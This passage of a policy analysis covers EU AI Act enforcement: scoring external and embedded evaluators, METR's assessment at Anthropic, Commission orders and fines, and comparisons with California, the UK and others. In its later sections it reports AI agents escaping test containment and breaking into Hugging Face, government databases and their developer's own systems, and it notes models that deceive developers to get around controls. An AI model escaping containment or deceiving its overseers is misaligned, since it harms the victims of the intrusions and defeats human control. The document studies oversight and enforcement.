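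The second exception applies when a company looks for a qualified evaluator and finds none. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it can't appoint one, it may go ahead without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that allows 20 business days for the call and 20 for the tests needs at least eight weeks, so starting a month before release is not a serious effort to find an evaluator.

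Some companies will have good grounds for this exception. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop advanced models, reported that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. But a company could also offer such a low fee or set such strict secrecy terms that hardly anyone can answer its call for evaluators. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the call, the applications and the reasons for rejecting them.

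### Why the AI Office must judge the evaluator too

Signatories include external reports in the Model Report they send to the AI Office. The office can compare these reports with the company's own results and use any gaps to decide what to ask next. If an evaluator finds a problem, the report is useful whoever wrote it, because the office can check the evidence. It is harder to interpret a report of no problems, since the model may be safe or the evaluator may have missed a problem.

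Suppose 30 of every 100 models have a serious flaw, and evaluators never raise false alarms. A skilled evaluator finds 90% of the flaws, so it misses three and gives 73 models a clean report. About 4% of those models are flawed. A weak evaluator finds 30% of the flaws, so it gives 91 models a clean report, and 23% of those are flawed.

A skilled evaluator can still give misleading reports if it is afraid of losing a customer. If the skilled evaluator finds 27 flaws but hides nine of them, 12 of its 82 clean reports are wrong, or about 15%, because it also missed three flaws. The AI Office might not be able to tell which clean reports are wrong.

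### The proposed scoring of evaluators

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop held that year at which Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed out that no clear framework showed which evaluators were trustworthy and in what areas. At the same event, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence criticised the usual practice, in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

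The AI Office is developing a system that scores external evaluators on how qualified and independent they are. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. The European Commission says the office selected 20 organisations for the workshop and experts from 19 took part. The proposal covers evaluators that companies hire under the Code, while separate rules govern the scientific panel and the independent experts the Commission appoints.

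An evaluator's qualifications include knowledge of the risk and skill in evaluating models. An independent evaluator is free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The participants gave positive feedback overall but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying how the scoring works and how to score financial and managerial independence. The office responded at the workshop and in a report published on 21 October. It describes the report as its current view and may revise it as the field develops.

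The office chose participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of them may later be scored under the system they helped shape. That was hard to avoid, because few other people know the work well enough to comment. But rights groups and equality bodies could usefully comment on the next version, since they have less to gain from lenient criteria.

In an invented example of how such a system might work, a small firm tests a company's model for hiring bias. The table gives the firm a score from 0 to 4 on each quality the office has named. The scale and the equal weights are illustrative.

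| Quality | Facts about the firm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Its staff include two former recruiters and a discrimination lawyer | 4 |
| Evaluation skill | Other testers use its methods, but it works only in English and German | 3 |
| Managerial independence | It shares no owners or managers with the provider | 4 |
| Financial independence | The provider supplies 60% of its income | 1 |
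| Operational independence | It runs its tests on the provider's computers, at times the provider chooses | 2 |
| **Total** | | **14 of 20** |

A university laboratory with no commercial ties but little experience of recruitment could also score 14, with 2 for knowledge, 2 for skill, 4 for each of the first two kinds of independence and 2 for the last. The total doesn't show that the laboratory might miss a bias and the firm might not report it. A minimum score for each quality would work better. If the minimum were 2, the firm would fail until it found other customers, however good its recruiters were.

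Strict minimums would shrink an already small pool of evaluators, and more companies could claim they had found no qualified evaluator. The office could reduce this problem by letting evaluators form teams. In the example, the laboratory could run the tests and write the report, while the firm's recruiters could help design realistic applications.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An external evaluator who receives a model for four weeks learns how the model behaves in the tests, but may learn little about versions the company never releases, earlier tests it abandoned or warnings from its own staff. In an embedded evaluation, qualified outsiders get employee-like access to the company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

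Several organisations have published proposals for this. GovAI, a research institute that also works on one of the AI Office's contracts, has written a white paper on embedded assessments. Apollo Research has published a set of principles, and the AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions in a public letter. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on the subject in January 2027, and the European Commission cites all three documents in its call for participants.

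The questions for that workshop show how much is unsettled:

- **Qualifications:** what embedded evaluators need beyond the usual criteria, how to credit earlier work that is confidential, and whether a regulator should publicly grade them.
- **Access:** which internal models and records they should see, whether they should stay continuously or visit periodically, and who resolves a dispute if they want to widen the assessment.
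- **Publication:** whether they may report the access a company refused, when the company may delete or delay findings, and how a report should show that deletions affect its conclusions.

The office also wants to discuss rotating individual evaluators and requiring a break before they take certain jobs. These measures would matter more for embedded evaluators than for those who test from outside, because people who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to share the staff's assumptions or hope for a job there.

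Embedded evaluators are probably well suited to assessing loss of control, since much of the evidence is in internal models and training records. They could also find out why a company dropped discrimination from its list of risks and whether it had discarded unfavourable test results. But they couldn't see which applicants employers hired, so they would still need evidence from the companies that use the model.

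Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Such teams would presumably answer to public authorities, so a company couldn't replace an evaluator whose findings it disliked. However, the Commission's powers over model providers don't include entering their premises, and it can demand access only for particular evaluations. A permanent team would therefore probably need the company's consent or a change in the law.

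Anthropic has voluntarily moved furthest towards this arrangement. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host outside evaluators. On 15 October, the company announced that it had begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

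SecureBio also works for the AI Office under one of its contracts. If the Commission wanted to appoint SecureBio to test one of Anthropic's models, it would have to take SecureBio's work for Anthropic into account.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This is relevant to the Code, which lists self-improvement and AI that builds better AI as possible sources of loss of control.

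METR's work with Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also received internal data on training methods, computing power, benchmark scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The access was therefore unusually deep but seems to have fallen short of the Commission's definition of an embedded evaluation.

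METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR allows for this uncertainty in its overall judgment and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

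METR also tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and the contributions simply add together, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

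Readers can check only part of METR's assessment, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions had occurred and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the deletions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge one of the most important conclusions.

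Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how to speed up research could help competitors. But a company could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence. METR's right to disclose the redactions reduces that danger, since readers at least know where evidence is missing.

### What a regulator can infer from such a report

The AI Office can learn most from the differences between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company said the speed-up from AI was less than a factor of two. In a confidential version that METR could read, it gave a central estimate only slightly below two. Anthropic added that a figure above two seemed plausible, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the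 company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement left out how close the company thought it might be to an important threshold, though it wasn't false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator that read only the public version would have had little reason to ask about this.

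The AI Office can also use METR's table of redacted evidence to decide what to request. If the Commission needs the redacted material to assess compliance, it could demand that material from Anthropic under Article 91, including trade secrets, and wouldn't have to accept METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

The report can't show whether Anthropic complied with the AI Act, because METR was studying the speed of research. It also can't show that the company's models are safe, or how fast they are improving at work without clear right answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the company as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding was narrower, covering only well-specified tasks.

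The weight the conclusions deserve also depends on METR's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that its authority lasts only as long as the company allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where living with or dating someone at the audited company would normally count as a conflict of interest.

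METR's record contradicts part of this criticism. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it received free use of the company's models. The finding that research had accelerated is weak evidence of independence, because Amodei had already publicly raised the same concern. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk in question was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one.

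The criticism that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. METR also can't order the company to change anything. The AI Office has the legal powers METR lacks, so METR's work would be most useful as a source of leads for the office to investigate.

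Even a fully independent evaluator would lack agreed standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" loss-of-control risk is premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Financial auditors, by contrast, can compare a company's accounts with established accounting rules. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence so that other researchers can challenge an evaluator's judgment.

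### Who should pay

Financial auditing has long faced the problem of evaluators who depend on the organisations they evaluate. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which funds a large profession but gives auditors a reason to keep clients happy. The best-known failure is that of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

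Regulators responded to such cases by restricting the practice of companies hiring their own auditors, without abolishing it. EU law limits the other services an auditor may sell to a listed company and generally requires the company to change auditors after a set number of years. If one such client pays more than 15% of an auditor's total fees for three years in a row, the auditor must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. The hypothetical hiring-bias firm gets 60% of its income from one provider, four times the threshold. The AI Office could easily add a similar threshold to its scoring, but it might have to be higher at first because the field is young and has few customers.

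Another option is for all providers to pay into a shared fund that pays evaluators a fixed fee. Financial auditing offers little direct evidence about this arrangement. Listed companies in the United States pay a levy to fund the body that inspects auditors, but each company hires and pays its own auditor.

The best evidence comes from environmental audits in Gujarat, India, where Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully than auditors the factories chose and paid, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment made several changes at once, so it doesn't show that the central pool would have worked alone, but it suggests that the AI Office should repeat a random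 sample of external tests, whoever pays for them.

The third option is for the regulator to assign evaluators, which would stop a company from choosing a lenient one. In England, a central body similarly appoints auditors for most local councils and sets their fees. Yet by 2023 hundreds of those audits were late, partly because too few firms had the staff or wanted the work. Assigning evaluators would face the same shortage in AI, where the Frontier Model Forum found few qualified assessors. The AI Office might also be slower to criticise an evaluator it had picked.

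Combining the last two options looks best for the Code's compulsory risks. Providers would pay into a fund, and a body separate from the AI Office's investigators would assign evaluators who meet the minimum scores. Signatories currently appoint their own evaluators, so either the Code would have to be revised or the companies would have to agree to the change. A compulsory levy would probably need legislation.

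Cost shouldn't be an obstacle. METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's work. If 5 to 15 providers each needed a study of that size for each of the four compulsory risks, the work would occupy roughly 12 to 37 people for a year. At €120,000 per person, that is between €1.5 million and €4.4 million. Even three times as much would be little for companies that spend tens of millions of euros or more on training a single model. Finding 37 people with the right skills and no close ties to those companies would be much harder.

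## Ordering changes, imposing fines and hearing the company

When the AI Office finds a problem, the Commission can order the provider to act (Article 93 of the AI Act), fine it (Article 101), or do both. Only a fine requires formal proceedings, in which the provider has a right to see the evidence and reply.

### What the Commission can order

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that the Commission can "request" from a provider. These requests are orders in practice, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

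| Measure | What the Commission must establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply with Articles 53 and 54** | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Publish a missing summary of the training data |
| **Reduce a risk** | The same, and an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" | Retrain the model or add a safeguard |
| **Restrict, withdraw or recall the model** | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Stop offering the model in the EU |

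Oddly, the harshest measures have fewer written conditions than an order to reduce a risk. In practice, the general EU principle of proportionality would limit when the Commission could use these measures, because it would have to explain why nothing milder would work.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. If the same meanings apply, withdrawing a model stops further supply, while recalling it also takes it away from customers who already have it. If a model runs only on the provider's own servers, the provider can do both by switching off access.

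When the Commission orders a measure, providers also have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, according to a recital reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page. Under that article, an authority must state its exact reasons and normally give the company at least ten working days to comment before it acts. In urgent cases it can act at once, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

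### The missing reference to Article 55

The Commission's power to order compliance covers only Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and EU representatives. It does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties specific to systemic risk. If a provider reports a serious incident three weeks late, for example, the Commission can't use this power to make it set up a faster reporting process.

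Lawfare describes a broader power to require compliance whenever the AI Office finds a breach. The recital on the Mishcon de Reya page partly supports this reading, because it calls for the obligations to be enforceable through requests for measures. But although a recital helps to interpret an article, it can't add to the article's list.

The Commission can still enforce Article 55 in other ways. It can fine a provider for a breach, accept binding commitments from it, or restrict the model. It can also evaluate the model and then order the provider to reduce a risk. This last method works well if the breach has left the model with a dangerous ability that testers can find, but poorly if the provider has failed to follow a procedure, such as reporting incidents or assessing a risk.

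If a company never assessed whether its model discriminates, the Commission can't simply order an assessment under the first power. The AI Office or its contractors would have to test the model themselves and find a serious concern before the Commission could order a remedy.

The omission could also affect the cases expected against OpenAI and Anthropic, because Stanciuc reports that the companies may be accused of failing to assess risks, a charge that falls under Article 55. Without first evaluating their models, the Commission could fine the companies or accept commitments from them, but it couldn't order them to reduce the risk.

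### How a promise becomes binding

Before ordering a measure, the AI Office can choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider. This is separate from the informal compliance dialogues, which the AI Office expects to continue and perhaps intensify now that it has formal powers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during the structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation first, so accepting commitments can be much quicker than issuing an order. It also avoids a dispute over whether the provider broke the law.

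Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. But competition law expressly lets the Commission fine a company for breaking such a promise. In 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking its promise to offer users a choice of web browser. Article 101 of the AI Act doesn't list broken commitments among the punishable acts, although the Commission could argue that they count as failure to comply with a measure. The safer route is to reopen the case, which the Commission's procedural regulation allows if a provider breaks its commitments, the measures prove ineffective or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

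A vague commitment, such as "We will continue to improve fairness", is of little use because nobody can prove that the provider has broken it. A provider could instead promise to have an outside evaluator test its model on matched pairs of CVs in eight languages before each release, and not to offer the model for hiring in any language where the gap between ethnic groups exceeds one percentage point.

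In competition cases, the Commission must publish a summary of the proposed commitments and give others at least a month to comment. The AI Act has no such rule, but the AI Office could consult equality bodies, which might notice, for example, that the eight languages don't include Romanian.

### Stopping a model before the investigation ends

Article 5 of the procedural regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also find a prima facie infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

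Suppose a provider is about to publish the weights of a new model. Its documents contain no assessment of cyber risk, and in a quick test the model breaks into a simulated hospital network. The missing assessment suggests a breach, and the case is urgent because nobody can retrieve the weights after publication. But if the provider had assessed the risk properly and followed all the other rules, the danger alone would not justify an interim measure.

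The European Commission gave a similar reason for interim measures in a 2026 competition case about AI assistants' access to WhatsApp. It argued that by the end of the investigation "it could be too late", because one company might already dominate the market.

Discrimination could qualify in principle, since the Act protects fundamental rights. Urgency would be harder to show if employers had already used a biased model for a year, even though people would keep losing jobs because of it during the investigation.

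A provider could also challenge the Commission's power to impose interim measures. Articles 93 and 101 don't mention such measures. The Commission created the power in an implementing regulation, which may set out detailed procedures but can't add essential new rules to the Act. The regulation sets no maximum duration and provides for interim measures only before the Commission opens proceedings. A short ban with a fixed end date would therefore be easier to defend in court than an open-ended one.

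### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four acts for which the Commission can fine a provider, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently:

- breaching the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to answer a request for documents or information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to carry out a measure under Article 93;
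- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation.

The same maximum applies to all four. Lawfare gives a lower limit of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit. The maximum is:

the larger of 3% × worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €300 million can be fined up to €15 million, or 5% of its turnover, because 3% would be €9 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

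The Act bases the ceiling on turnover in the "preceding financial year". In competition law that means the year before the decision, and if the same applies here, the ceiling would rise during a long case against a fast-growing company. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, interprets turnover as that of the whole corporate group. On this reading, a developer with a turnover of €300 million would face a ceiling of €600 million if it belonged to a group with a turnover of €20 billion.

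Within these limits, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take account of binding commitments and of promises made under the Code of Practice. The Act doesn't require the Commission to lower the fine because of these promises, so a company that signed the Code and then ignored it may not get a reduction.

The requirement of intent or negligence protects a company that made a reasonable mistake. For example, a provider might follow the Code's steps carefully and then drop discrimination from its list of risks. If a court later decided that discrimination was a systemic risk, the Commission might still struggle to prove negligence.

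The summer's break-ins happened before the Commission gained the power to fine, and EU law forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. The Commission would have a stronger case against a breach that continued after it gained that power, such as a risk assessment that still ignored escapes from tests.

### An invented case from opening to judgment

On 1 March 2027, a provider with a turnover of €20 billion answers a request about how it tested its model for hiring bias. It leaves out two tests in which the model shortlisted far fewer applicants from a minority group. In June, an employee sends those tests to the AI Office through the whistleblower tool.

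The Commission opens proceedings against the company on 1 September 2027 for giving a misleading answer and for failing to assess discrimination as a systemic risk. The first charge is much less open to challenge, because the second depends on the disputed meaning of "systemic risk".

**Preliminary findings.** The Commission sends its preliminary findings on Tuesday, 1 February 2028. The provider must have at least 21 days to reply in writing, starting on the next working day, so the deadline can't be earlier than 22 February. The provider can ask for more time, as it can with a request for information. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

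The reply can't exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or nearly 40,000 words in total, so a provider can make a detailed argument. Annexes that only contain evidence don't count towards the limit, so the provider can attach its full test results. The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing.

**Access to the file.** The provider can now ask to see the Commission's evidence. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. As a rule, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance can read the full file. If they want the provider itself to see a further document, they have one week to request a version it can read.

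This protects secrets but makes it harder for the provider to defend itself. If the AI Office used a contractor's secret hiring test, the provider's outside experts could look for mistakes in it, but they couldn't show the questions to the engineers who know the model best. Normally, nobody on the provider's side can see the Commission's own notes or the scientific panel's correspondence.

The Commission can close the case or impose a fine. Suppose it drops the discrimination charge and fines the provider €90 million, 15% of the maximum, for the misleading answer in November 2028. Article 101 contains no formula for the amount, so the Commission would have to explain it in terms of how serious the omission was and how long it lasted.

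The provider has two months, plus ten days under the court's rules, to challenge the decision before the General Court, part of the Court of Justice of the EU. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Either side can then appeal to the higher court on points of law. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend the duty to pay.

**Time limits.** The Commission had until 1 March 2032 to impose a fine for the misleading answer. Opening the case restarted the period and moved the limit to 1 September 2032. Further restarts could extend it to 1 March 2037 at the latest, not counting time in court. For a continuing breach, such as a missing risk assessment, the period starts only when the breach ends. The Commission normally has five years to collect a fine after it becomes final.

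### Where each tool works and fails

An order to comply with Articles 53 and 54 works well when a required document is missing, which the AI Office can easily check, but it does nothing about a harmful model whose documentation meets every requirement.

An order to reduce a risk is suitable when the provider can fix the flaw, such as a bias in the model itself. But the fix may work only on the test that revealed the problem. If the provider retrains its model to treat German and Turkish names alike, the model may still disadvantage Roma applicants. The AI Office therefore needs to test the model again, preferably with new questions.

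A restriction can stop harm quickly, but it also affects every European business that relies on the model. Europeans saw a similar effect in June 2026, when the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to "abruptly disable" both models for all users, as Reuters reported in *EU assesses impact of US AI restrictions on Anthropic models* (2026). Euronews quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that such models also had benefits for cyber-defence.

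A restriction limited to the EU is a poor defence against cyberattacks. A criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon, while the hospital's security staff would lose access to it. Such a restriction works better against discrimination, because the harm comes mainly from employers in Europe using the model. The Commission could also limit the disruption it causes by restricting only the model's use in hiring.

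A recall fails if people have already downloaded the model's weights. The provider can take down its own copy, ask platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same, and tell customers to stop using the model. It can't delete the copies on other people's computers or the models others have made from them. The people most likely to ignore a recall are those who want to use the model for crime, so even 99% compliance might not reduce the danger much.

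Recalling downloadable weights is still useful against discrimination by ordinary businesses. A recruitment firm that wants to stay within the law would probably stop using the model, especially if national authorities checked. To prevent a model's use for weapons or cyberattacks, the Commission has to act before release, when an interim measure can still keep the weights private. It often learns of a large model months before release through the duty to notify, but it needs to start checking the provider's risk assessment as soon as it is notified.

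A fine suits a breach that has already happened or a company that refuses to cooperate. It can deter others, but it doesn't repair the model or compensate a rejected applicant, and it comes late. The Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act two years after opening the case, and AI companies now release several models in that time.

Even the maximum fine may not deter a very large company. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue, and an early release could be worth more than that. The Commission could also find it hard to collect a fine from a foreign developer with no assets in the EU, especially one that gives its model away.

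Combining the tools is often best. In the hiring case, the Commission could accept precise commitments on testing and still fine the provider for hiding results. Without the fine, companies would learn that they could withhold evidence and negotiate if caught.

### The recall warning and US pressure

On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked Regnier about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", Cornelißen reports. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

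Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. The warning may have strengthened the AI Office's position in its talks with the companies. OpenAI announced faster incident reporting five days later, but it had already promised a new framework, so the timing is weak evidence that the warning worked.

The Commission also has to consider how the United States would react, because most of the leading providers are American. After the €890 million Google fine in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. In December 2025, the US government had barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

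These threats have not stopped the EU from fining American companies, since the Google fine came after the action against Breton. But they could affect which tools the Commission chooses. Commitments involve no large fine for the White House to attack, but they can also be the better remedy, so outsiders may not know why the Commission preferred them. Outsiders could judge this more easily if the Commission published the commitments and its reasons for accepting them. The Commission can also point out that the US government restricted two leading models in June, although that helps it defend a restriction more than a fine.

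Cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could be the first test of how the Commission handles this pressure. By 6 December 2026, it had not opened proceedings against any model provider under the AI Act, ordered a measure or imposed a fine. Formal cases against the two companies would set a precedent for how AI developers must contain their agents, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). Opening them wouldn't establish that either company had broken the law. The procedural regulation sets no deadline for finishing an investigation apart from the limitation periods.

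## How enforcement works outside the EU

American states mostly rely on developers to publish information and report incidents, while the US and British governments test models that companies agree to share. South Korea and China have wider legal powers, but South Korea's fines are very small. The table compares these regimes with the EU's.

| Regime | Models covered | Main risks | Enforcer | Can it demand access to a model? | Who tests | Maximum penalty |
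|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designated | Systemic risks | European Commission | Yes | Providers, outside evaluators, AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **California** | Over 10^26 operations | Catastrophic risks | Attorney General | No | Developers | $1 million per violation |
| **New York** (from January 2027) | Over 10^26 operations | Catastrophic risks | New state office, Attorney General | No | Developers | $1 million, then $3 million |
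| **US federal government** | Those that companies share | National security | None | No | Federal testing centre | None |
| **UK** | Those that companies share | Serious security risks | None | No | AI Security Institute and contractors | None |
| **South Korea** | Over 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria | Safety risks | Science ministry | Documents and inspections | Developers | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
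| **China** | Generative AI offered to the public | Illegal content, discrimination, other harms to rights | Internet regulator and other agencies | Technical support during inspections | Providers or firms they hire | Suspension, and fines under other laws |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. By the usual formula for training compute, a dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to exceed California's threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would fall under the EU's rules but not California's.

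The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to a California Assembly analysis.

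The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030.

California's SB 53 goes further than the EU's rules in two respects. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so the law clearly covers some unreleased models. The public can also report an incident involving a model, whereas the EU's public complaint tool excludes breaches by model providers.

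California has few ways to check what developers send it under SB 53. The law gives no authority the right to test a model or see its weights. A developer can black out trade secrets in its published documents if it describes the deletions and keeps the full text for five years. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

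The Hugging Face break-in exposed another gap in California's SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the break-in fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual death, injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's Code, by contrast, expects developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is hurt.

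Late amendments to California's SB 53 limited some incident categories to incidents that caused actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, asked the state to tighten the law. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach someone else's security and expose confidential information.

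### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can also use older, broader laws. On 16 November 2026, he sued OpenAI's foundation and its company in state court in San Francisco. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the law on public nuisance, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers a whole community.

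The complaint makes five main allegations, which OpenAI can still contest in court:

- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, with safeguards removed and too little oversight.
- In the weeks before the break-in, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it discovered the attack only when Hugging Face told it.
- It misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring, and it broke its own internal policies.
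- Its agents attacked other targets too, including foreign government databases with health information and OpenAI's own systems. The company admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It obstructed the investigation. In reply to subpoenas, it supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to remove the danger and stop the unlawful conduct. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state also wants damages, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties, which punish a company instead of compensating its victims. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted a million misled customers as a million violations, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion, far above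 anything SB 53 allows for a single breach. A judge could count far fewer violations and would decide the actual amount.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins, so the complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI described its safeguards inaccurately.

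The deception claim looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because the court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. A public nuisance normally has to affect a considerable number of people, and the break-in had one main victim. The state will presumably use the 80 other incidents to argue that the danger is ongoing and general.

General laws have an advantage over the AI Act here because they don't depend on whether OpenAI had placed the model on the market. California can therefore avoid the dispute over unreleased models that could weaken the Commission's case. But a judge will have to decide what counts as adequate containment without detailed rules.

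The two investigations could help each other. In November the Commission asked OpenAI how many incidents there had been, and it can now compare the answer with the figure in the complaint. The Commission can also fine a provider directly for an incomplete answer, whereas Bonta has to persuade a court that OpenAI's replies to the subpoenas were inadequate.

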